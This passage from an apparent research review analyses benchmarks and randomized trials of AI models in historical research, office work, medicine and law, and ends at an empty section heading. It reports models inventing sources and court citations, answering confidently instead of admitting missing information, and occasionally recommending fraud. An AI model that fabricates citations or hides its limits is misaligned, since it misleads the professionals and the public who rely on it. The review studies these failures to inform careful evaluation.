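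Models also tended to confuse the institutions of different dynasties. Some did not distinguish the Ming and Qing metropolitan examination from its Tang and Song counterpart. Models in the other tests inserted obsolete letters into Russian books and applied new Chinese statutes to old disputes. The causes may differ, but in all three cases the models mixed up periods. Anyone using a model for historical work therefore has good reason to check whether its claims fit the date.

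### When experts disagree

Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were too subjective or contested to have stable marking criteria. This made the grading more consistent, but it also removed some of the questions on which historians most need good judgement. A high score on the remaining questions would show that a model knows what historians agree on, but it would be weaker evidence of how well the model handles questions they still dispute.

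A marking key has to state what earns a point. Suppose half of the experts on a poem think its narrator is sincere and half think the narrator is mocking the reader. A well-argued answer for one reading would fail under a key written by the other group. If markers from both groups judge answers by their conclusions, no answer that takes a side can satisfy more than half of them. A score of 50% would then reflect disagreement among scholars, not a weakness in the model. Philosophy has the same problem, since a good reading of a difficult passage may be valuable because it departs from the accepted one.

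Examiners can avoid part of this problem by grading the argument instead of the conclusion. They can check whether an answer quotes the text accurately, addresses evidence against its argument and describes rival readings fairly. Experts will still disagree on these points, so several should grade each answer independently, and the results should include how often they differed. Graders can also compare answers with scholars' essays without knowing which is which, though a win rate doesn't show whether they preferred the reasoning or the prose.

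Models did badly on ProHist-Bench's criteria for describing scholarly views. Most models met between 2% and 12% of these criteria, and the best met 23%. Gao and colleagues interpret this as an inability to resolve conflicts between historical records. But the criteria require answers to cover recent scholarship and the connections between scholars' positions, so the models may not have known the literature. The whole benchmark also has only 97 of these criteria.

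Close study of a few answers can reveal faults that a rubric would miss. HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* examines how Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Doubao interpreted five clippings from 1945 Chinese newspapers. It criticizes the models for imitating human interpretation without enough historical knowledge or the ability to admit uncertainty. Five clippings are too few to estimate how often the models fail in this way.

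### Finding and citing sources

Reference books doubled the historians' average score on ProHist-Bench. Gao and colleagues also gave the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which helped much less. On factual questions, the seven proprietary models averaged 24.5 with the passages and 19.7 when told to answer as a senior historian. On historical reasoning, they averaged 17.7 with the passages and 26.7 with the instruction. Irrelevant passages may have distracted the models.

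Wikipedia is a poor substitute for the specialist works behind the reference answers, so this test did not fairly measure whether models can do research. In law, good search tools made a large difference. Models with access to a good historical library might improve as much as the historians did, or they might fail to find the right books.

ProHist-Bench penalizes invented sources by less than a tenth of the points on an average question, according to its published weights. Artificial Analysis has a stricter rule for legal tasks, under which one material hallucination forfeits all credit. That rule is probably closer to what historians need, since a reader who finds one invented document in a footnote has reason to doubt the rest.

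A better test would give a model a research question and access to a library catalogue and an archive. Graders could quickly check that each cited source exists, but would need longer to read it and check that it supports the claim. Judging which important sources the model had missed would be hardest, because historians with different views of the subject would disagree about which ones are important.

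## Tests of models on administrative and office work

Administrators spend much of their time making new files from existing ones. A compliance officer reads a new policy and writes a checklist, and a medical secretary turns a doctor's dictation into a letter. They also make or prepare decisions about particular people, such as whether a family still needs a social worker. A model that does the paperwork well could still be bad at these decisions.

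### Comparing models' documents with professionals'

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) began with nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the occupations in each sector whose workers earn the most in total and do most of their work on computers. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists all 44 occupations, including administrative services managers, compliance officers, social workers and order clerks.

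Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the *GDPval* tasks from their own work and supplied their own finished versions. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In an example from the *GDPval* poster, a concierge at a Hawaiian golf club needs an illustrated guide to booking accommodation for new members. The model receives one file with the steps and another with screenshots, and has to turn them into a branded PDF.

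For 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with the task writer's. Each model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The files had no labels, but graders could sometimes have guessed which came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

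Claude Opus 4.1 did best in September 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. It calls all three figures wins, although Patwardhan and colleagues' figure for Claude includes ties.

Scores then rose quickly. In December, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discussed a score of 70.9%, and the poster gives the top model about 74% wins and ties. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same page shows Gemini slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, so Gemini's 18-point deficit on GDPval is not a general weakness.

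Some of the rise may come from training aimed at this kind of task. OpenAI published the instructions and source files for the 220 tasks, and reported in 2025 that extra training had improved an experimental GPT-5's score. But the rise is large, and competing companies' models improved too, so it is good evidence that models now produce documents that professionals often like at least as much as a colleague's.

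### Differences between occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that in 2025 the best models came closest to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale. The government category covers five occupations, including social workers and administrative services managers. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes one task as a report to a chief of police on buying new rifles. Writing such a report is quite different from deciding a citizen's case, so a good score in this category is weak evidence of how well models would handle casework.

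In some occupations, every model scored low. This agreement is limited evidence that AI is weak in those occupations, because all the models faced the same five tasks and were compared with the same professionals' work. If those professionals were unusually good, every model would do badly. Five tasks also give an imprecise estimate, since three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

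*JobBench*, which also scores agents by occupation, shows that a model's overall score can be a poor guide to its performance in one job. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score, 38.9, but scored only 19 on the work of bookkeeping and accounting clerks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.7 overall and 51 on bookkeeping. If that difference is real, an accounts office that chose by overall score would have picked the wrong model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13 on the same work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0, and such large differences between related models suggest that chance plays a big part.

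### Why the models lost

GDPval's graders wrote down why they preferred one document to another, and Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort these reasons into categories. The table combines some of the categories and shows how often each appeared, as a share of all the work the tested model produced.

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file, content or visual | 8.0% | 9.2% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
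| Wrong file format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Broken formatting or unusable file | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual error | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

For all four models, graders cited omissions at least about three times as often as factual errors. Omissions also caused most of the severe harm in Wu and colleagues' medical cases. A checklist of required contents is therefore useful in both fields, and an office can write one before it sees the model's work.

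The low figures for factual errors may not mean such errors were rare. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but the reasons in the table cover only about 18% of its work, so at least two-thirds of its losses have no specific explanation. Graders were also choosing between documents, and a grader who preferred the clearer of two budgets may not have checked every sum in it.

GPT-5's work was often usable even when it lost to a professional's. When other experts rated a set of these losses, they considered about 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because they recommended fraud. They considered roughly half usable but weaker than the professional's work, and 23% better than it. If those losses were typical, about 18% of all GPT-5's work was unfit for use and just under 2% was potentially catastrophic.

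Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time a professional would save by trying the model once, checking the result and redoing the task if necessary. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time for checking, *w* is the share of the model's work that is good enough, and *H* is the professional's time without AI. *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109. With GPT-5, *w* was 0.39 and *M* was under five minutes, which gives a total of about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. GPT-4o would have wasted time, because its work was so rarely good enough.

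If *w* rose to GPT-5.5's 0.849 and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 175 minutes. Checking would then take more than 60% of the time, so staff would have a strong incentive to skip it. The formula doesn't include the harm from the rare catastrophic mistake they would miss by doing so.

### Why slides beat plain text

Models' scores on GDPval varied widely by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on spreadsheets, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets.

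The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design sway graders, so a model can score higher for neat formatting even when its content is no better. This fits the results for Claude, which stood out for its formatting and beat GPT-5 on every file type except plain text, where formatting hardly matters.

An experiment with GPT-5 also gives this explanation some support. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to check its files carefully, especially their appearance, and had it choose the best of four attempts. The share of its slide files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. But the instructions also covered correctness and wordiness, so better formatting may not have caused the whole gain.

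File type may also reflect the kind of task. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work. A spreadsheet task might mainly involve arranging figures, while a plain-text task might be a reply to an angry customer, where tone and judgement matter more. Models could be worse at the second kind of work whatever the file format.

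If appearance explains the gap, the content of the slides and spreadsheets may be as weak as that of the plain text, and an office should discount their higher scores. If the kind of task explains it, the higher scores are genuine, and the office should be careful mainly with plain-text work. Both explanations are probably partly right. Researchers could test them by removing the formatting from the models' and professionals' work and having new graders compare the content.

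The size of the gap is also uncertain, because PDFs, spreadsheets and miscellaneous files made up more than 80% of the work, leaving few plain-text tasks. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since 2025.

### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval gives a model one detailed request and accepts one answer. Graders considered 89% of the 220 requests well specified. In an office, a manager might instead ask for "the usual report" and leave an assistant to find out which one. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context.

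The tasks also don't require communicating with other people, using proprietary software, drawing on extensive unwritten knowledge or accessing personal information. The model can't revise its work in response to a client's comments. Some government trials test office assistants with real colleagues and files, but they rarely compare the results with an expert's work on the same task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer model that asks focused questions when a missing detail could change the outcome. It gives examples of this behavior but no score.

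Graders often disagreed about which document was better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional as 0, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two graders' scores. Average agreement was 71%, compared with the 50% expected if graders chose winners by coin toss. If there were no ties and one document was always better, graders who each picked the better one 82% of the time would agree about 71% of the time.

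Such disagreement adds noise, but it tends to pull scores towards the middle, so it can't explain scores above 80%. The automated grader that OpenAI released agreed with professionals 66% of the time. It did less well on the output of OpenAI's strongest models, perhaps because it is based on GPT-5 and models often rate their own answers too highly.

Tests of longer work on a computer give lower scores. In its September 2026 launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported no GDPval score, but it reported 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on that test and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. On OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. That score includes partial credit, so an office that needs the whole job done should expect a lower success rate.

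These percentages can't be compared directly with GDPval's. On GDPval, a document with an error can still win if the professional's version is worse, but an unfinished update to a customer's record counts as a failure no matter how a colleague would have done. GPT-5 won or tied 39% of comparisons on GDPval but completed 12% of Vidgen and colleagues' consulting tasks. The tasks also differ, but the different standards of success probably explain some of the gap.

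### Following a family's progress

A large Canadian child welfare agency wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system longer than others. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could track the families' progress. Each family had a plan of agreed activities, such as attending a parenting programme. The model read a caseworker's note and judged whether it showed work or progress on an activity.

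The researchers compared the model's answers with a person's on 6,031 notes from 100 cases. Agreement beyond chance was 0.60 out of 1 for cases that lasted up to 145 days. It fell to 0.40 for cases of 233 to 387 days and was 0.47 for the longest cases. The notes were about the same length in all the groups, so note length doesn't explain the drop.

Most of the decline came from false alarms. The model wrongly found progress in 27% of the irrelevant notes from short cases and 47% of those from the 233-to-387-day group. It missed 13% to 15% of the relevant notes in every group. Moon and colleagues found that long cases often developed in ways the plan did not cover. For example, a plan might call for better communication between a parent and child, but house arrest might then prevent the parent from visiting.

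Some of the errors came from how the researchers set up the test. They had removed names to protect the families, so the model could not always tell which parent had done something. It also didn't recognise some local abbreviations and forms. For privacy, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that could run on their own computers. A leading model might do much better, so the level of agreement is a poor guide to what AI can do in social work.

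Agreement may also have dropped because the notes were hard for people to judge. In one case, separated parents were supposed to see a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated instead. The researchers had to discuss whether this counted as progress on the plan, and agency managers and frontline workers could reasonably disagree about it. Without a second person's independent answers for all the notes, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the model's errors.

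### Admitting what it doesn't know

In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models in Dutch. They tested factual accuracy and honesty separately because experts at the City of Amsterdam had told them they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is honest about its limits. A wrong answer from a public office can cost someone a payment, whereas a person who is told "I don't know" can look for the answer elsewhere.

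The honesty test has 530 prompts that a model cannot or should not simply answer, for instance because they contain a false premise or lack essential information. A resident might ask when a permit expires without saying which permit. The score is the share of prompts on which the model acknowledged the problem.

GPT-5 had the highest factual score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. A city that chose its chatbot by factual accuracy alone would therefore have picked the model least likely to warn residents about its limits. Mistral Medium 2505 showed a similar pattern, with 0.75 and 0.21. The older GPT-4o was also strong on facts but scored higher on honesty, at 0.43. Samson and colleagues suggest that training models to seem helpful may reward confident answers.

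The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, which may have hurt GPT-5 more than models without that feature. The factual questions came from translated tests of general knowledge and reasoning, not from Dutch rules on benefits or taxes. So the results are better evidence that the two abilities can diverge than of how any model would perform at a municipal help desk.

The benchmark also covers two writing tasks. Nearly all the models earned the second-highest of five ratings for simplifying official Dutch. GPT-5 earned the second-lowest for summarizing, but the researchers scored the summaries with BERTScore, the similarity measure that barely distinguished good history answers from bad ones. GPT-5 may have worded its summaries differently from the reference versions.

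### Writing a letter and deciding a case

If a benefit requires six months' residence and an applicant has lived in the city for five months and 28 days, a model could write a clear, courteous letter that mistakenly grants the benefit. A grader who compared the letter with a colleague's might prefer the model's.

Models are plausibly better at producing such documents than at making the decisions in them. The strongest support comes from tests that measure both skills on the same material. All the models Shi and colleagues tested were worse at citing the right statutes than at stating the facts of a case, and the medical agents Liu and colleagues tested sometimes recommended a test in a note without ordering it.

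Other results are less clear. The models Li and colleagues tested in cardiology scored only six points lower on calculating patients' risk scores than on writing admission records, even without a calculator. The models Huang and colleagues tested did badly mainly on cases governed by an older law. These results suggest that models can often apply rules to particular facts, and that their failures are concentrated in certain kinds of case.

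Comparing GDPval with the child welfare study would exaggerate the difference. GDPval's best scores come from leading models whose work was compared with that of professionals, while the child welfare study used a small model and treated a person's answers as correct. GDPval includes accountants and social workers, some of whose tasks may involve applying rules, but its published results don't separate these tasks from the rest. None of the public-sector tests covered here required a model to work out a person's tax bill or entitlement to a benefit.

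The evidence justifies checking the decision separately from the letter, but is too weak to estimate how much worse models are at decisions. A direct test would have models and caseworkers decide past benefit or tax cases whose outcomes had survived review, and write the letter for each. One group of experts would mark the decisions and another would mark the letters. The researchers could then change one fact, for example by moving the applicant's arrival date back a week, and see whether the decision changed when it should.

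## Randomized experiments with people using AI

A caseworker who checks a letter drafted by a model may catch a wrong decision in it, or may miss the error and sign the letter. Researchers have run randomized experiments with consultants, doctors, members of the public and law students to find out how people use a model's output.

Most of these experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o or other models that newer ones have replaced, so their results are out of date as a guide to what AI can do. They are still useful for studying how people respond to right and wrong advice, which probably changes more slowly than the models do.

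### A case designed to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the 2023 experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. It involved 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group, of whom 385 developed an idea for a new shoe and 373 advised a company on its brands. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to continue without AI, to use GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 with videos and documents giving a short overview of how to use it effectively.

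The shoe assignment had 18 parts, including dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work from simple instructions.

The researchers wanted the brand assignment to be one that consultants would solve and GPT-4 would fail. They based it on a business case of the type the firm uses in job interviews. Participants had to tell a chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary data, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the files.

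| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the brand case, the two groups with AI were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without it, though most of their members still got the right answer. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand and never corrected a consultant who would have been wrong alone, it misled about 16% of the consultants who would have been right on their own, or 29% in the group that also saw the overview.

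The 19 points measure how consultants responded to one failure that the researchers had arranged. Another case that GPT-4 got wrong might have given a very different figure, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Still, many of the consultants missed the error, even though they were capable people doing familiar work with part of their bonuses at stake.

Their managers might have missed the errors too, because a reader who judged by the quality of the argument would often have preferred the wrong advice. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. After adjustment for differences between consultants, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7, while correct ones written without it averaged 6.0.

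The overview slightly improved the shoe work, but consultants who saw it did 10.6 points worse on the brand case than those given GPT-4 alone. That difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with effects ranging from a gain of about one point to a loss of about 22. The overview group also finished sooner, which suggests that learning to use GPT-4 well made people more willing to rely on it. Training people on where a model fails might have a different effect.

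Weaker consultants seemed to gain most on the shoe tasks. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 31%, while those in the upper half improved by 11%. These figures compare the first task with the later ones, so they probably exaggerate how much AI narrowed the gap. People who do badly once tend to do better the next time, partly because bad luck contributed to their low score. This effect could be large here, since consultants who scored a point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the later ones.

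### Good advice that doctors ignore

Early medical trials found that giving doctors a model that outperformed them did not always help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues) compared 50 physicians, some of whom could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources while the rest had only those sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than both groups.

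A second trial from that period, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patients. Here GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, and physicians who used it spent about two minutes longer on each case. It would be surprising if models were more useful for managing patients than for diagnosing them, since AI agents working alone do worse at treatment planning than at diagnosis. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the two trials also differed in scoring and in the information available to physicians.

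GPT-5 helped more in a trial of 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave them complex cases and let them list up to three diagnoses. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then could change their answer after seeing a suggestion GPT-5 had produced in advance. They included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

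The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, 12 points below the control group. The doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or they may have been weaker by chance. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the benefit than the AI group's 32-point improvement. The control group also had no other reference sources, so GPT-5 might add less in an ordinary clinic.

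Much of the potential benefit was lost because doctors ignored good advice. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that just one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. That figure may understate overreliance, because the 69 seem to be all the correct first answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor and could not have misled them.

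How doctors work with a model may affect how much of its ability they can use. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bentegeac and colleagues summarize, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on which of two ways they worked with it. The AI scored 90% alone, so doctors who used it closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between doctors without AI and the model. Doctors in the kidney trial closed about half of the gap, and those in the first GPT-4 trial closed only about an eighth. But these trials used different cases and models, so the way doctors worked with the AI may not explain the difference.

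### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure overreliance directly by putting mistakes into the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice as well as conventional sources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the ChatGPT-4o advice on three of the six cases.

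According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the advice. Those who received the altered version, which had errors planted in three of the six cases, scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18 percentage points less often. These are averages over all six cases. If the harm was confined to the three cases with errors, the drops on those were about 28 and 37 points.

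Overreliance does not explain all of this drop, because physicians with altered advice also lost the benefit of good suggestions. A physician who noticed every planted error and ignored the advice could still have scored lower than one who received a correct diagnosis, and no group worked without AI for comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in another simulated study, wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their unaided level.

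A similar problem affects estimates of how often doctors follow wrong advice, because a doctor and a model may make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this well in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in randomly chosen ones.

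When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they had seen the suggestion and 38.8% if they had not. On these figures, about 70% of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the study's three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

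*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of advice from GPT-4 in a trial with 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 cases from brief notes and scans. A single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. A step-by-step explanation raised it by 12.2 points.

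When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, 25% to 31% of radiologists' answers matched it if they had seen the single diagnosis or the step-by-step explanation. They might have made the same mistakes at least as often without GPT-4. When they had seen the list of five diagnoses, 63% to 80% of their answers matched its incorrect first item. The list format may not be the cause of the higher share, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in that format and on only four or five in the others. Radiologists may also find some of the additional cases difficult.

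The benefit of step-by-step explanations is also uncertain. GPT-4 was right more often in that format (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The explanations still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where its correctness was the same in every format.

### Help that does not reach the patient

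The doctors in the kidney trial received advice based on a complete description of the case, while a person at home has to decide what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what difference this makes with 1,298 people in the UK in 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. They listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

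The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. When given the full medical scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%.

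The control group chose an action about as well as the AI users and was better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of AI users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have.

The transcripts show two large losses of information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, so the success rate had already fallen by roughly 26 percentage points before they gave a useful suggestion. It fell by at least another 34 points between that suggestion and the user's final answer.

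The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more of it later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

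The second loss arose partly because the models offered wrong conditions alongside right ones. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%, so users had little success picking out the right suggestions. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but users would still have to recognize good advice.

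When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people did. Its results for each scenario were also unrelated to how often real people succeeded. A hospital that tests a chatbot only with simulated patients could therefore overestimate its overall success and approve it for the wrong situations.

### Legal work, task by task

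The early legal experiments, like the early medical ones, found limited benefits. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomized trial of AI in legal analysis, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

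A trial with newer tools had better results. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal product that draws on a collection of legal sources. The 127 law students each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The tasks included emailing a client and writing a memo.

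LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks. Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six. The tools were especially useful for complex work such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. A student who had learned from GPT-4 to use AI only for simple questions would have missed some of the largest benefits. Both tools are now out of date as well, so these results may not apply to current ones.

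A later trial at the University of Minnesota followed about 100 law students through several stages of one problem. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to combine the source materials did that task 50% to 70% better than those who did not. They also did better at the next stage, when nobody could use AI. Their better early work may have given them a stronger basis for their own analysis.

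In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The law school's account attributes the decline to AI replacing careful thought. That is plausible, but some strong drafts may have been marked too generously the first time, and these would tend to get a lower second mark whatever tool the students used. No group revised without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline AI caused.

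### Did people do worse where the model was weak?

The answer depends on two habits, correcting one's own mistakes when the model is right and abandoning a correct answer when the model is wrong. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *a*, independently of each other. When only the model is right, the person accepts its answer with probability *u*. When only the person is right, the model misleads them with probability *m*. Using the model then changes the person's accuracy by

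*a*(1 − *h*)*u* − (1 − *a*)*hm*.

The first term is the gain from good advice and the second is the loss from bad advice. If *h* is 60%, *a* is 80%, *u* is 50% and *m* is 30%, accuracy rises by 12.4 percentage points. If the model is right only 30% of the time and nothing else changes, accuracy falls by 6.6 points. The same cases are often difficult for both people and models, which would make both the gains and the losses smaller.

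The trials fit this account reasonably well. Consultants using GPT-4 did better on work it could do and worse on the case it couldn't do. The kidney specialists mostly received good advice, so their main problem was failing to use it. But the evidence that people do worse where a model is weak comes mainly from errors that researchers selected or planted. The Spanish simulation used the assistant's own mistakes, but couldn't establish that seeing them made doctors more likely to repeat them.

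Expertise seems to give only partial protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

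Other trials are less informative about expertise. Consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the brand case, but this figure combines people with and without AI. In the kidney trial, benefit did not differ significantly by experience, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

Experts also have less to gain from a model. Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time and is misled only 15% of the time, half as often as the person in the earlier example. With the same model, the specialist's accuracy falls by almost a point, because the specialist makes few mistakes for it to correct. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, although the study may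 not have been randomized. A hospital might therefore benefit more from offering such a tool to doctors treating problems outside their specialty.

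## Records of AI in use at work

The people in these experiments worked on cases that researchers had chosen. At work, people decide what to give an AI model, and their mistakes reach judges, patients and colleagues. Court rulings, staff surveys, medical records and chat logs document part of this use and its consequences.

### Invented cases in court

A lawyer who asks a model for precedents may get a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects rulings on such incidents in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. Sixteen months earlier it had 154, according to Cottrill Research's *Real Life Examples of Risks Associated With AI Hallucinations* (2025).

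Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Most entries involve fake citations, and some involve other kinds of invented argument. Each entry records who used AI, which tool, what was wrong and what penalty followed. The database covers any party to a case, which can include people without a lawyer, so the total is not a count of lawyers' mistakes. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, described the list more narrowly, as lawyers who had been caught in the act.

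More people now use AI, judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes, and a ruling can come months after the filing, so the fourteenfold growth isn't evidence that models got worse.

The total can't be turned into an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many fakes went unnoticed. Suppose courts have caught 2,000 faulty filings. If that is half of all the faulty filings, and AI helped to write 200,000 filings, the error rate is 2%. If it is a tenth, and AI helped to write 10 million, the rate is 0.2%. Testers can calculate a rate because they know how many questions they asked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools.

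The database also doesn't show which legal tasks models do worst. A fake citation is unusually easy to prove, because an opponent who looks up the case won't find it. Nobody can catch a missing argument that way, and a bad contract or letter of advice may never come before a judge. In Drozdov and colleagues' test of legal research, far more answers left out something important than failed on their citations alone. A database of caught errors would make citations look like the main problem even if omissions did more damage.

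The cases are better evidence about users than about models. Anyone could have found many of these errors in minutes by looking up the citation, but the filings still went to court. This shows that overreliance happens in real legal work, though not how common it is.

### Office assistants in two government departments

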